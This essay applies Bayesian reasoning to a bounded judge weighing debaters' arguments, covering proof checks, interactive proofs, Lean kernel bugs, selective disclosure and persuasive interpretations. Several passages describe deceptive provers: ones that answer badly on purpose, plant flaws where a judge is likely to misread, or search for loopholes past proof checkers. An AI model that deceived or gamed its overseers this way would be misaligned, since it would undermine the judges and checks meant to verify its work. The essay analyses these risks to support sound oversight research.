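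new P(H) = the sum, over each such fact, of new P(the experience revealed it) × old P(H | the experience revealed it)

The defender's answer seems right for the second row, where the extra information is easy to state. Yablo's reply is stronger for the third and fourth rows, where the information consists of vague impressions about which coin was which.

An argument can cause the same trouble. With Garber's numbers, the judge's credence in the bug given X was 0.75. Suppose the bug could make the crashes inevitable through either code that runs during overnight testing or code that runs only on the live server, and the judge thinks these equally likely. Testing would probably have revealed the first, so the judge's credence in the bug would be only 0.6 in that case, against 0.9 in the second, which average to 0.75. If the demonstration goes through the live-server code, the judge should move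 to 0.9, and its credence in the bug given X has changed. If the judge followed the demonstration imperfectly and is only 80% sure that it went through the live-server code, its credence should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84.

In this case the judge could have foreseen both possibilities and set a credence for each. But a judge may also notice something it had never considered. While following the debater through the job schedule, it might see that a disk clean-up also runs at midnight, and realize that such crashes are more likely without the bug than it had assumed. Its credence in H given X then falls, even though the debater has proved exactly what they promised. A bounded judge sets even its conditional credences without finishing the calculation, so its 0.75 left out the clean-up, which someone with unlimited time would have taken into account.

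If a judge decides in advance what credence to give H on learning X, then learns X and settles on a different credence, it should be able to name what else it learned. Learning that the crash goes through code the tests never run is a good reason to depart from the earlier number, but the debater's fluency is not.

### Should a judge expect to change its mind?

A judge who conditionalizes cannot expect an argument to make it more confident on average. With Garber's numbers, it has a 0.4 chance of learning X and moving to 0.75. If it learns that X is false, it moves to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. The average is

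0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.4

which is its present credence. So if learning X would support the bug, learning that X is false must count against it. A judge who is almost sure how a demonstration will turn out should move only a little if it is right. For example, if success has a probability of 0.9 and would raise the judge's credence from 0.4 to 0.42, failure should lower it to 0.22.

This principle still holds in the example with two kinds of code, where rigidity fails. The judge has a 0.2 chance of moving to 0.9, a 0.2 chance of moving to 0.6 and a 0.6 chance of moving to 0.17, and the average is again 0.4. The principle requires only that the judge foresaw the possible outcomes and gave each one a probability.

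A bounded judge may not have those probabilities, but Pettigrew shows that a weaker form of the principle still applies. The judge's present credences must be a weighted average of the credences it plans to have after each possible outcome, with the same weights for every sentence. In his example, someone is about to learn whether A and B are both true, but has no credence in "A and B".

| | A | B | A or B |
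|---|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Planned credence if both are true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planned credence if they are not both true | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

Weights of 1/6 and 5/6 work in all three columns. For A, 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4. The plan is acceptable as long as some set of weights works, even if the person never thought of 1/6 as the probability that both are true.

A judge with credence 0.4 in the bug violates even this weaker rule if it plans to move to 0.6 when the demonstration succeeds and to 0.5 when it fails, because no weighted average of 0.6 and 0.5 equals 0.4. Such a judge would accept 40 cents today for a bet that pays $1 if the bug exists, then buy the bet back for at least 50 cents after the debate, losing at least 10 cents whatever happened. It should either raise its credence now or plan to lower it if the demonstration fails.

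*Logical Induction* contains a theorem called "no expected net update", which is a version of this for its own setting. As time passes, the difference between a sentence's price today and the market's estimate of its price on a chosen later day shrinks to zero. Like the other guarantees, this one holds only in the long run.

Even the weaker rule applies only to outcomes the judge has planned for. If a debater mentions a nightly backup that the judge had never considered as a cause of the crashes, the judge's old credence need not be an average that includes its new one.

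The principle also assumes that the judge trusts its future credences. If the judge expects a speech full of jargon to leave its credence at 0.5 whether or not the speech contains a good argument, it should treat that later credence like a reading from a thermometer that runs too high and correct for the error, rather than move to 0.5 in advance.

A judge can look for such errors by recording its credences before and after each speech. Suppose that, over several hundred debates, its credence in the answer favoured by the last speaker rises by an average of 0.08 after the last speech. The judge could have predicted that rise, so either its earlier credences were too low or the last speech influences it too much. If it later learns the right answers, it can find out which by checking whether its credences were more accurate before or after the last speech.

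## What a judge learns when a proof passes a check

When a debater finishes arguing that the bug entails the crashes (X), the judge observes only that it followed the argument and found no mistake, or that a checking program accepted the argument. Unsound arguments sometimes pass these checks too, so the judge should treat a pass as evidence for X, not as a guarantee.

With Garber's numbers, the judge's credence in the bug is 0.75 given X and about 0.17 given not-X. If the judge ends the speech 80% sure of X, Jeffrey conditionalization gives

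0.75 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.63

A judge that treats "I found no mistake" as if it meant X will move to 0.75 instead.

The judge can calculate the 0.8 from its track record. It began with a credence of 0.4 in X, or odds of 2 to 3. Suppose it finds no mistake in 90% of sound proofs and in 15% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.8. Halving the 15% would raise the credence to 0.89, while increasing the 90% to 100% would raise it only to 0.82. A judge that overlooks more mistakes when it likes the conclusion should use a figure higher than 15% for those proofs.

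Even a perfect check raises this judge's confidence to at most 0.75, because X is only evidence for the bug. A similar limit applied in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that he had earlier lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, after the two companies refuted a related hypothesis. The new proofs raised his confidence to 96%. He accepted the theorem, but it is only modest evidence for P ≠ NP.

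### Fifty steps with a 1% chance of error

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw it missed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the proof has none is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. For 200 steps, it is about 0.13.

The judge's credence in X should be higher than 0.61, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. If learning of a flaw would return the judge's credence in X to 0.4, its credence now should be 0.605 + 0.395 × 0.4, or about 0.76.

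Independence often fails because steps share assumptions. If the debater has misread the log's time zone, every step that mentions midnight is wrong. Flaws then come in clusters, so more demonstrations have none. In the extreme case, either every step is flawed or none is, and the chance of no flaw is 0.99. If no demonstration has more than one flaw, the chance of no flaw is 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. A judge that knows only that each step has a 1% chance of being flawed can therefore say only that the chance of no flaw lies between 0.5 and 0.99.

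When two people check the same step, the second check is less useful if they tend to make the same mistakes. If two readers each miss 10% of flaws and their oversights are independent, only 1% of flaws will get past both of them. But if they learned the same wrong rule about time zones, they could both miss the same 10%.

The 1% is also an average over ordinary steps. A dishonest debater can put the flaw in the step this judge is most likely to misread, in which case the judge's record with honest arguments is a poor guide to the chance of missing it.

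### Checks that hold against every prover

Computer scientists have designed checks that avoid this problem. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests a powerful prover's claim, usually with the help of random choices. Two numbers describe how well the test works:

- Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover.
- Soundness error is the greatest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted.

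A Bayesian judge can treat completeness and soundness error as likelihoods. Completeness is the probability that a proof passes the check if the claim is true, and soundness error is an upper limit on that probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives the table C. Repeating the multiplication would be slow. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use a faster test due to the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds:

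1. The verifier picks a random column r of 0s and 1s.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two answers.

If C is right, the answers always agree, so completeness is 1. If some entry of C is wrong, changing the digit of r that multiplies this entry changes the difference between the answers. So at most one of the two versions of r makes the answers agree, and the soundness error is at most 1/2.

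If the judge draws a new random r for each test, a false claim passes k tests with probability at most (1/2)^k, which is below 1% after 7 tests and below one in a million after 20. The judge can rely on the tests being independent because it draws each r itself, after the prover has committed to C.

The judge also doesn't need to know why the prover made the claim. If the claim is false, a liar, a careless prover and a brilliant one all have at most a 1/2 chance of passing, because none of them can predict r. Completeness, however, depends on how the prover behaves in the many protocols where it must answer questions. A prover with a true claim could answer badly on purpose, so a failed check may be stronger evidence about the prover than about the claim.

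Random checks are efficient only if an error shows up in many places. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer who reviews an AI-written conference schedule by checking one randomly chosen requirement in each round, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. The organizer would need 59 passed checks to bring the soundness error below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be quicker.

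The PCP theorem shows that, for a large class of problems, a prover can encode a solution so that the verifier learns something useful from just three randomly chosen bits (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). This works because the encoding spreads any error across the whole text.

These methods need a mathematically precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for "this program crashes on these inputs" but not for "this contract is fair." Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false when a computation can consult human judgement as a black box. They respond by making two provers compete.

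### What a 1% soundness error does not mean

Suppose the release has 1,000 functions, exactly one of which contains the bug, and a prover says a particular function is the buggy one. The judge has no reason to think the prover knows more than the judge, so its credence in the claim is 0.001. The check always passes the buggy function and passes each of the others 1% of the time, so about 10 of the other 999 would also pass. If the named function passes, the judge's credence should rise to about 1 in 11, or 0.09.

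So an accepted claim can still have a 91% chance of being false when the soundness error is 1%. The table gives the judge's credence after acceptance, assuming that completeness is 1 and that false claims pass as often as the soundness error allows.

| Soundness error | Credence was 0.001 | Credence was 0.01 | Credence was 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.985 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |
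| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | over 0.99999 |

In the log-file case, the judge starts with a credence of 0.4 in X, so even the weakest of these checks raises that credence to 0.985. The judge's credence in the bug is then 0.74, almost the full 0.75.

The middle column fits a recent case in mathematics. The exponent ω describes how the time needed to multiply two tables grows with their size. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω is 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. A colleague who had been 99% sure of 2 should be undecided after a check with a 1% error rate, but almost certain of 9/4 if the error rate is one in a million.

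The prover's knowledge and motives still affect the judge's starting credence. If the judge thinks the prover has found the bug and wants to report it honestly, that credence should be well above 0.001. The judge should also count attempts, because a prover that submits 100 false claims to a check with a 1% error rate can have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Training models to give checkable answers

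AI researchers have used the same division between prover and verifier to train models. Zhang and colleagues trace this work to prover–verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. The aim is for a model to learn to give answers that a weaker verifier can check, and the theoretical question is when the equilibria of such a game are valid proof systems. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found that this kind of training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. The result is encouraging, but an average improvement among human raters does not limit which wrong solutions a prover could get them to accept.

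Noga Amit and colleagues' Self-Proving Models (2025) come closer to an interactive proof. A fixed verifier, specified by hand, questions the trained model about each answer. The verifier must guard against wrong answers from every possible prover, but the model only has to convince it on typical problems.

In Zhang and colleagues' own 2026 proposal, a person questions a language model and may make mistakes while checking its answers. Let q be the greatest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and let c be the least chance that the person executes it correctly. In the worst case, a bungled check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

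1 − c(1 − q)

For a Freivalds test with q = 0.5 and a person who is 99% reliable, the chance that a false claim passes one check is 0.505. The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/0.505, or about 1.98, and a failed check ends the review. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. This takes five passes, since four give a score of about 15 and five give about 30.

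Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds without assuming that the rounds are independent. Each round's bound must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, which rules out a prover that learns the person's weaknesses and exploits them. The person can also follow up suspicious answers, as long as each round includes a known chance of a random check. Zhang and colleagues note that the score is "not a posterior probability", and a claim with a starting credence of 0.001 would still probably be false after five passes.

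More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues compare five Freivalds tests with multiplying the tables directly, given the same total effort. Their targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
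|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random tests meet both targets, but this result depends on an assumed figure for how mentally demanding each task is. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets both targets, with limits of 3.4% and 96.6%. Choosing between the methods would require measuring how often people make these mistakes.

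Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person, so they do not provide those measurements. On two sets of hard questions, answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. A model verifier's acceptance is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested that pair on similar questions.

### Proof assistants and the remaining doubt

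In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of an untrusted proof (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). The judge no longer has to compound a 1% doubt over 50 steps, or over 17 million lines. Its doubt about the whole proof depends mostly on whether the kernel works and whether the formal statement means what people think it does.

This kind of check used to be slow. According to Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help verifying one of his own proofs in December 2020, and a team finished the Lean version in July 2022. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that formalizing a 145-page paper he had co-written took about 36 hours. When formalization took a team 19 months, a judge could infer little about whether a proof was sound from the lack of a Lean version,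 but now the judge has some reason to ask whether anyone tried to produce one and failed.

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, although Lean's developers write on its website that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". Ramana Kumar had published the proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture (a well-known claim about whole numbers), which exploited a programming error in the kernel. de Moura (2026) says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the error. The same proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated error in nanoda.

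A judge can't multiply two checkers' failure rates as if they were independent when the prover is searching for a way past both. Two unrelated errors would almost never affect the same ordinary proof, but such a prover can construct a proof that exploits both. The old kernel had a soundness error of 1 against a prover that knew about the error, and running it again would not have helped. A judge using that kernel would have needed to consider who wrote the proof and how hard they had looked for a loophole.

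Lean's developers have since added four more kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude, under close human supervision, wrote one of them along with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is itself consistent. Errors could remain in the compiler or other software that runs the kernel, so the developers also made a version in a second language, Rust. The official kernel checks the consistency proof, but this circularity would hide a problem only if that particular proof happened to trigger an error in the official kernel.

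### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one people wanted to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting such claims, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3.

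If someone mistakenly formalizes a claim as a false statement, nobody could prove that statement, so an attempt would probably expose the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because a proof of it will pass. For example, someone formalizing "the bug causes these three midnight crashes" might write "the bug causes a crash at some time". Lean could then accept a correct proof that gives the judge much less reason to suspect the bug.

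Checking the statement can itself be a large task. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

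Sometimes the formal statement is not meant to match the paper's main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to the same post, in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A judge who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean" should ask which statement Lean checked.

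A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem without supporting the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for a Lean version of this argument, but the chatbot returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

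They found a less obvious mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not say that the written estimate is wrong, and they agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, but this worst-case result does not show that translations of ordinary papers usually fail.

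After Lean verifies a theorem, the judge may still need to check the debater's explanation of it. Suppose Lean confirms X, and the debater's written explanation traces the crashes to code that overnight testing never runs. Lean's acceptance alone justifies a credence of only 0.75 in the bug. The explanation would raise that to 0.9, but the judge must check it first.

### Proofs that few people can follow

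OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof, with a Lean version, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for years and called the paper with the proof "impossible to read" without AI help.

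Her difficulty is hardly evidence against the theorem, because she would have had the same trouble with a correct proof that was badly written. Lean's acceptance is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it does not help her see why. For results without Lean code, a reader has much less evidence. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, includes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." By mid-November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had a Lean version.

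In late November OpenAI proved that, in a standard theoretical model, a Fourier transform of N samples needs roughly N times the square root of log N operations. The transform breaks a signal into frequencies. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that the formal statements in the Lean proof are short and readable, and that they match the main results of OpenAI's paper. Within a day, a blogger, Ikesan, had rebuilt the proof in about four hours on his own computer and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions.

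Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3 and confirmed that the checking procedure rejected the altered version. This was a useful test, because a procedure that accepts everything would also have accepted the real proof. His work removed most of the doubt about whether OpenAI's files contained a complete proof of the stated theorem. It did not remove the doubt about the kernel, because he used Lean's standard one, and he also applied four software patches by hand.

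Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song checked a different AI-generated result themselves. Their paper gives a deterministic algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, in time proportional to the network's size. They wrote that AI had produced the main ideas and that they then worked "to first carefully verify, and then to simplify and clarify the treatment", as Aaronson quotes them.

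Someone who trusts these authors learns that three experts found the argument valid. The three may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent checks. Simplifying the proof also helped by leaving fewer steps that could be flawed. If it cut the proof from 200 steps to 50, and each step had an independent 1% chance of an unseen flaw, the chance that the proof was flawless would rise from 0.13 to 0.61.

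Other experts have had to form a view before checking a result. OpenAI's release contained an algorithm that multiplies n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most researchers had believed impossible. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote that he had not checked most of the details but found the result plausible. He took it seriously partly because of the company's record. Relying on that record is reasonable for a first estimate, provided it includes claims as surprising as this one.

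### Does a probabilistic check count as a proof?

Mathematicians often use the randomized Miller–Rabin test to check whether a large number is prime. Each round uses a randomly chosen number and passes a non-prime with probability at most 1/4. After ten rounds, the soundness error, which is the chance that a non-prime passes every round, is below one in a million. Even so, many mathematicians would not call passing ten rounds a proof that the number is prime.

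Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason for treating probabilistic proofs differently from conventional ones. Conventional proofs can contain mistakes, and a long one may be more likely to mislead its readers than ten rounds of a probabilistic test. A defender of conventional proof can reply that a correct proof leaves no possibility of error, whereas a correctly executed test can still give the wrong answer. But a bounded judge does not know whether the proof in front of it is correct, so this reply doesn't help it choose between the two methods.

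In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Kenny Easwaran defended the mathematicians' preference on other grounds. An ordinary proof is transferable, meaning an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps. Someone who reads a record of the primality test must also trust that its author chose the numbers at random. A dishonest author could have searched for ten numbers that make a non-prime pass the test, and the record would look the same.

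Fallis's argument seems right for a judge deciding what to believe after running the test itself. Easwaran's argument matters when the judge has to justify its verdict to someone else, or when a debater presents results from a random test the judge did not run. In both cases, the person who needs convincing can repeat the test with fresh random numbers. A Lean proof of 17 million lines isn't transferable in Easwaran's sense either, because no expert can consider every step, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checker.

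## Arguments chosen by someone who wants to win

Lean can confirm that a debater's argument is valid, but a debater who wants to win will have chosen it from the valid arguments available because it favours their side. Such a selected argument can be true and valid and still mislead a judge who ignores how the debater chose it.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can leave some out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. If buyers treat each such sign as though they had come across it themselves, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make them believe anything. Yudkowsky says buyers should instead update on the fact that the arguer chose to mention the sign,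 taking into account how the arguer selects what to say.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to show an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room in each of the following cases, but the chance that switching wins depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times in three. If the host opens door 2 whatever is behind it, the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

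In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right conclusion depends on why they reported those three.

The same problem arises with arguments about a log file that the judge has already read. Suppose the log has ten odd entries. The timing bug would account for each entry with probability 2/3 if the release has the bug (H), and with probability 1/3, by coincidence, if it does not. The entries are independent in either case, and the judge's credence in H is 0.4. A debater then proves that the bug would account for the fourth, sixth and ninth entries.

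| How the debater chose the three entries | Likelihood ratio | New credence in the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Picked them before working out what the bug explains | 8 | 0.84 |
| Looked for any three that the bug explains | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| Listed every entry that the bug explains | 1/16 | 0.04 |

In the second row, the debater would almost certainly find three suitable entries if the bug is present, but would also do so 70% of the time if it is absent. In the third row, the judge can infer that the bug fails to explain the other seven entries. The proofs are identical in all three cases. A judge can get evidence as strong as the first row's by picking the entries itself and asking the debater about them.

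### How hard was the argument to find?

A judge should not ignore a debater just because they chose their side in advance. A convincing argument for a false claim is often hard to find, so a debater's success is some evidence that the claim is true.

Suppose a debater would find a convincing argument for H with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so hearing such an argument raises the judge's odds on H from 2:3 to 2:1, a credence of about 0.67. A more skilled debater might find one with probability 0.8 when H is false, and still 0.9 when H is true. The ratio is then only 1.125, and the credence rises to about 0.43. If the debater could always find a convincing argument, whether or not H is true, hearing one should not change the judge's credence.

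The judge also learns something if the debater has a fair chance to speak and produces no convincing argument. The judge should treat a weak argument the same as no argument, because a debater who had a stronger one would have used it.

| Debater | Finds an argument if H is true | Finds one if H is false | Credence after an argument | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
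| Better at defending false claims | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Better at defending any claim | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Equally likely to be either of the first two | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

A judge that cannot tell how able the speaker is should average the probabilities, as in the last row. A convincing argument raises the judge's credence that it is facing the more able of the two debaters from 0.5 to 0.61, so the next argument from the same debater should move the judge a little less.

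A tester can estimate these probabilities by having the debater defend false answers to questions that the tester can answer but the judge cannot. If the debater convinces the judge in 80% of these tests, its next convincing argument deserves little weight.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments, since a selected fact, such as the blue stamp, is still evidence. People who dislike an argument usually know the best points on their own side already, so they have no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more of them.

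A speaker may gain from a judge's uneven skill even if the judge responds sensibly. In *Rational polarization and ambiguous evidence*, Dorst (2021) models a judge with a credence of 0.5 in a claim. The judge hears an argument for the claim that is equally likely to be good or bad. Its credence would rise to 0.8 if it knew the argument was good and fall to 0.2 if it knew the argument was bad. But the judge becomes 90% sure that a good argument is good, and only 60% sure that a bad one is bad. Its credence therefore ends at 0.74 after a good argument and 0.44 after a bad one, for an average of 0.59, which is higher than the initial 0.5.

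So whoever supplies the arguments can expect the judge's credence in their side to rise. Ordinary conditionalization rules out such an expected rise, but it is possible for Dorst's judge because that judge is unsure which credence its evidence supports. If good arguments are easier to recognize than bad ones, a judge who hears many arguments for one side will tend to move towards that side.

### What to conclude from silence

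Economists study silence in games where a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In the simplest of these games, withholding fails completely. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in games, explains why. Suppose the judge knows that the debater has worked through all ten log entries and can prove every result.

1. A debater who can explain all ten entries will show all ten, to avoid looking like one who can explain only nine.
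2. The judge can then infer that anyone who shows fewer than ten cannot explain all ten. A debater who can explain nine is now the best of the rest, and will show all nine.
3. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, so every debater shows everything that helps.

Economists call this unravelling. It works because the judge assumes the worst case consistent with what it has seen. If the debater explains three entries, the judge concludes that the bug explains only three, as in the bottom row of the first table.

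*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) describes several ways unravelling can fail. For example, showing evidence may be burdensome, or the judge may not know what evidence the speaker has. The second problem is common in debate, because a debater who says nothing about an entry may not have worked it out.

With Garber's numbers, the judge's credence in the bug was 0.4, and would rise to 0.75 if it learned X (that the bug entails the crashes) or fall to about 0.17 if it learned that X is false. Suppose the debater arguing for the bug never mentions X. If the judge is sure that the debater has worked out whether X is true, it infers from the silence that X is false, and its credence falls to 0.17. If there is only an even chance that the debater has worked it out, the credence falls to 0.31. A proof of X would raise the credence to 0.75 in both cases, since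 the debater cannot fake a proof.

Rappoport proves a general version of this result. Suppose a judge comes to expect more evidence from a speaker, in the sense that the judge's belief shifts probability towards speakers who could pass for less informed ones by withholding something. The judge then responds no more favourably than before to anything the speaker might show. This holds in the equilibrium that is best for the judge, whatever the judge's preferences are. A debater would therefore like the judge to think that the debater has had little time to study the code. Rappoport connects the theorem with a finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

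This seems to conflict with the second table, where silence counted less against a debater who was better at defending false claims. The results differ because that debater's extra skill was in making false claims convincing, which Rappoport's speakers cannot do. A judge that hears no argument should ask how likely this debater was to find a sound one if it existed.

Uncertainty about the speaker's ability can hurt the speaker too. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a speaker who publicly commits to one experiment, then can privately run more and reveal only the results it likes. If the audience is unsure enough about how many more the speaker can run, and the speaker has an incentive to disclose selectively, it does worse than if it could commit not to do so. A debater with a good case may therefore gain by letting the judge see its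 whole search for arguments.

### When an opponent can fill the silence

A second speaker might reveal what the first one leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) find that this competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically and is well informed about the subject and about what each party wants, because such a judge can rely on the sceptical inference that drives unravelling. If the judge lacks that skill or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

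In the log-file case, an opponent who wants the judge to reject the bug as the cause will point out the seven entries it doesn't explain, so the judge doesn't have to infer anything from silence. But if both speakers want the judge to blame the bug, and disagree only about which engineer introduced it, neither has a reason to mention those entries.

Opposed interests help the judge only if the opponent has worked out what to say. Suppose the opponent can show that the bug fails to explain two entries, but has not worked out that it also fails to explain five others. If the judge weighs the three successes against the two failures as though they were a random sample, its credence in the bug will rise from 0.4 to 0.57. With all ten results, its credence would fall to 0.04. If the judge cannot tell how able the opponent is, it cannot tell whether an unchallenged argument is sound or too hard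 for the opponent to answer.

Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has exactly two sides, because someone then has a motive to present each piece of evidence. He adds that real questions often have more than two sides.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that an audience can be worse off with more speakers when revealing evidence takes effort or money. In that case, each speaker reveals less when the others reveal more. A debater might skip the work of writing a long formal proof because another debater may supply one.

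### New interpretations of known facts

A speaker can also mislead a judge who already has all the facts, by choosing how to interpret them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies an audience that compares the interpretations it hears and adopts the one that makes the known data most probable.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that every company had the same unknown chance of success, and initially treats all values of that chance as equally likely. The investor therefore gives the sixth company a 57% chance. A promoter says that something changed after the second company, so only the last three are relevant. Using only those three raises the forecast to 80%. The results have a probability of 8.3% under the promoter's interpretation and 1.7% under the investor's, so the investor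 switches to the promoter's interpretation, even though the original assumption was true.

The promoter chose where to put the change after seeing the results, and the investor doesn't account for that. Suppose the investor had assigned a probability of 1/2 to no change and 1/8 to a change at each of the four possible points. Averaging over all five possibilities gives a forecast of about 70%. If the investor had instead been 90% sure that nothing changed, the forecast would be about 61%.

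The audience's existing knowledge limits the persuader. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that an interpretation that makes the data very probable cannot also change beliefs very much. An interpretation that moves a judge's credence in the bug from 0.4 to 0.8 can give the crashes an overall probability of at most 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A judge whose own interpretation gave the crashes a probability of 0.1 will accept the new one. If its own interpretation gave them 0.8, it will reject any interpretation that gives them less, so nobody can raise its credence in the bug above 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

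Persuaders can most easily mislead a judge who finds the facts hard to explain. Extra facts, such as those in a longer log, make this harder if they have only one reasonable interpretation, but easier if they are open to many.

An opponent helps less here than in Milgrom and Roberts's setting. If one persuader always wants the audience's estimate to be higher and another always wants it lower, and the audience will consider any interpretation, its beliefs end up where they were before it saw the data. Suppose the opponent says that servers like this one always crash at midnight, with or without the bug. That interpretation gives the crashes a probability of 1, and no rival can give them a higher one, so the judge returns to 0.4, its estimate before it saw the log.

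Telling the truth can also put the promoter's opponent at a disadvantage. If the investor will consider any interpretation, the promoter can raise the forecast to 99% against an opponent who gives the true one, but only to 76% against an opponent who gives a false one that happens to lead to the correct forecast. The false interpretation works better because it fits the past results 29 times as well as the true one.

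Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider an audience that demands a better fit from speakers with a stake in the outcome. Such an audience responds less to all data and can still be misled by some interpretations.

These results depend on an audience that judges interpretations mainly by fit. A debate judge can do better by checking each interpretation against proofs and the records of other releases.

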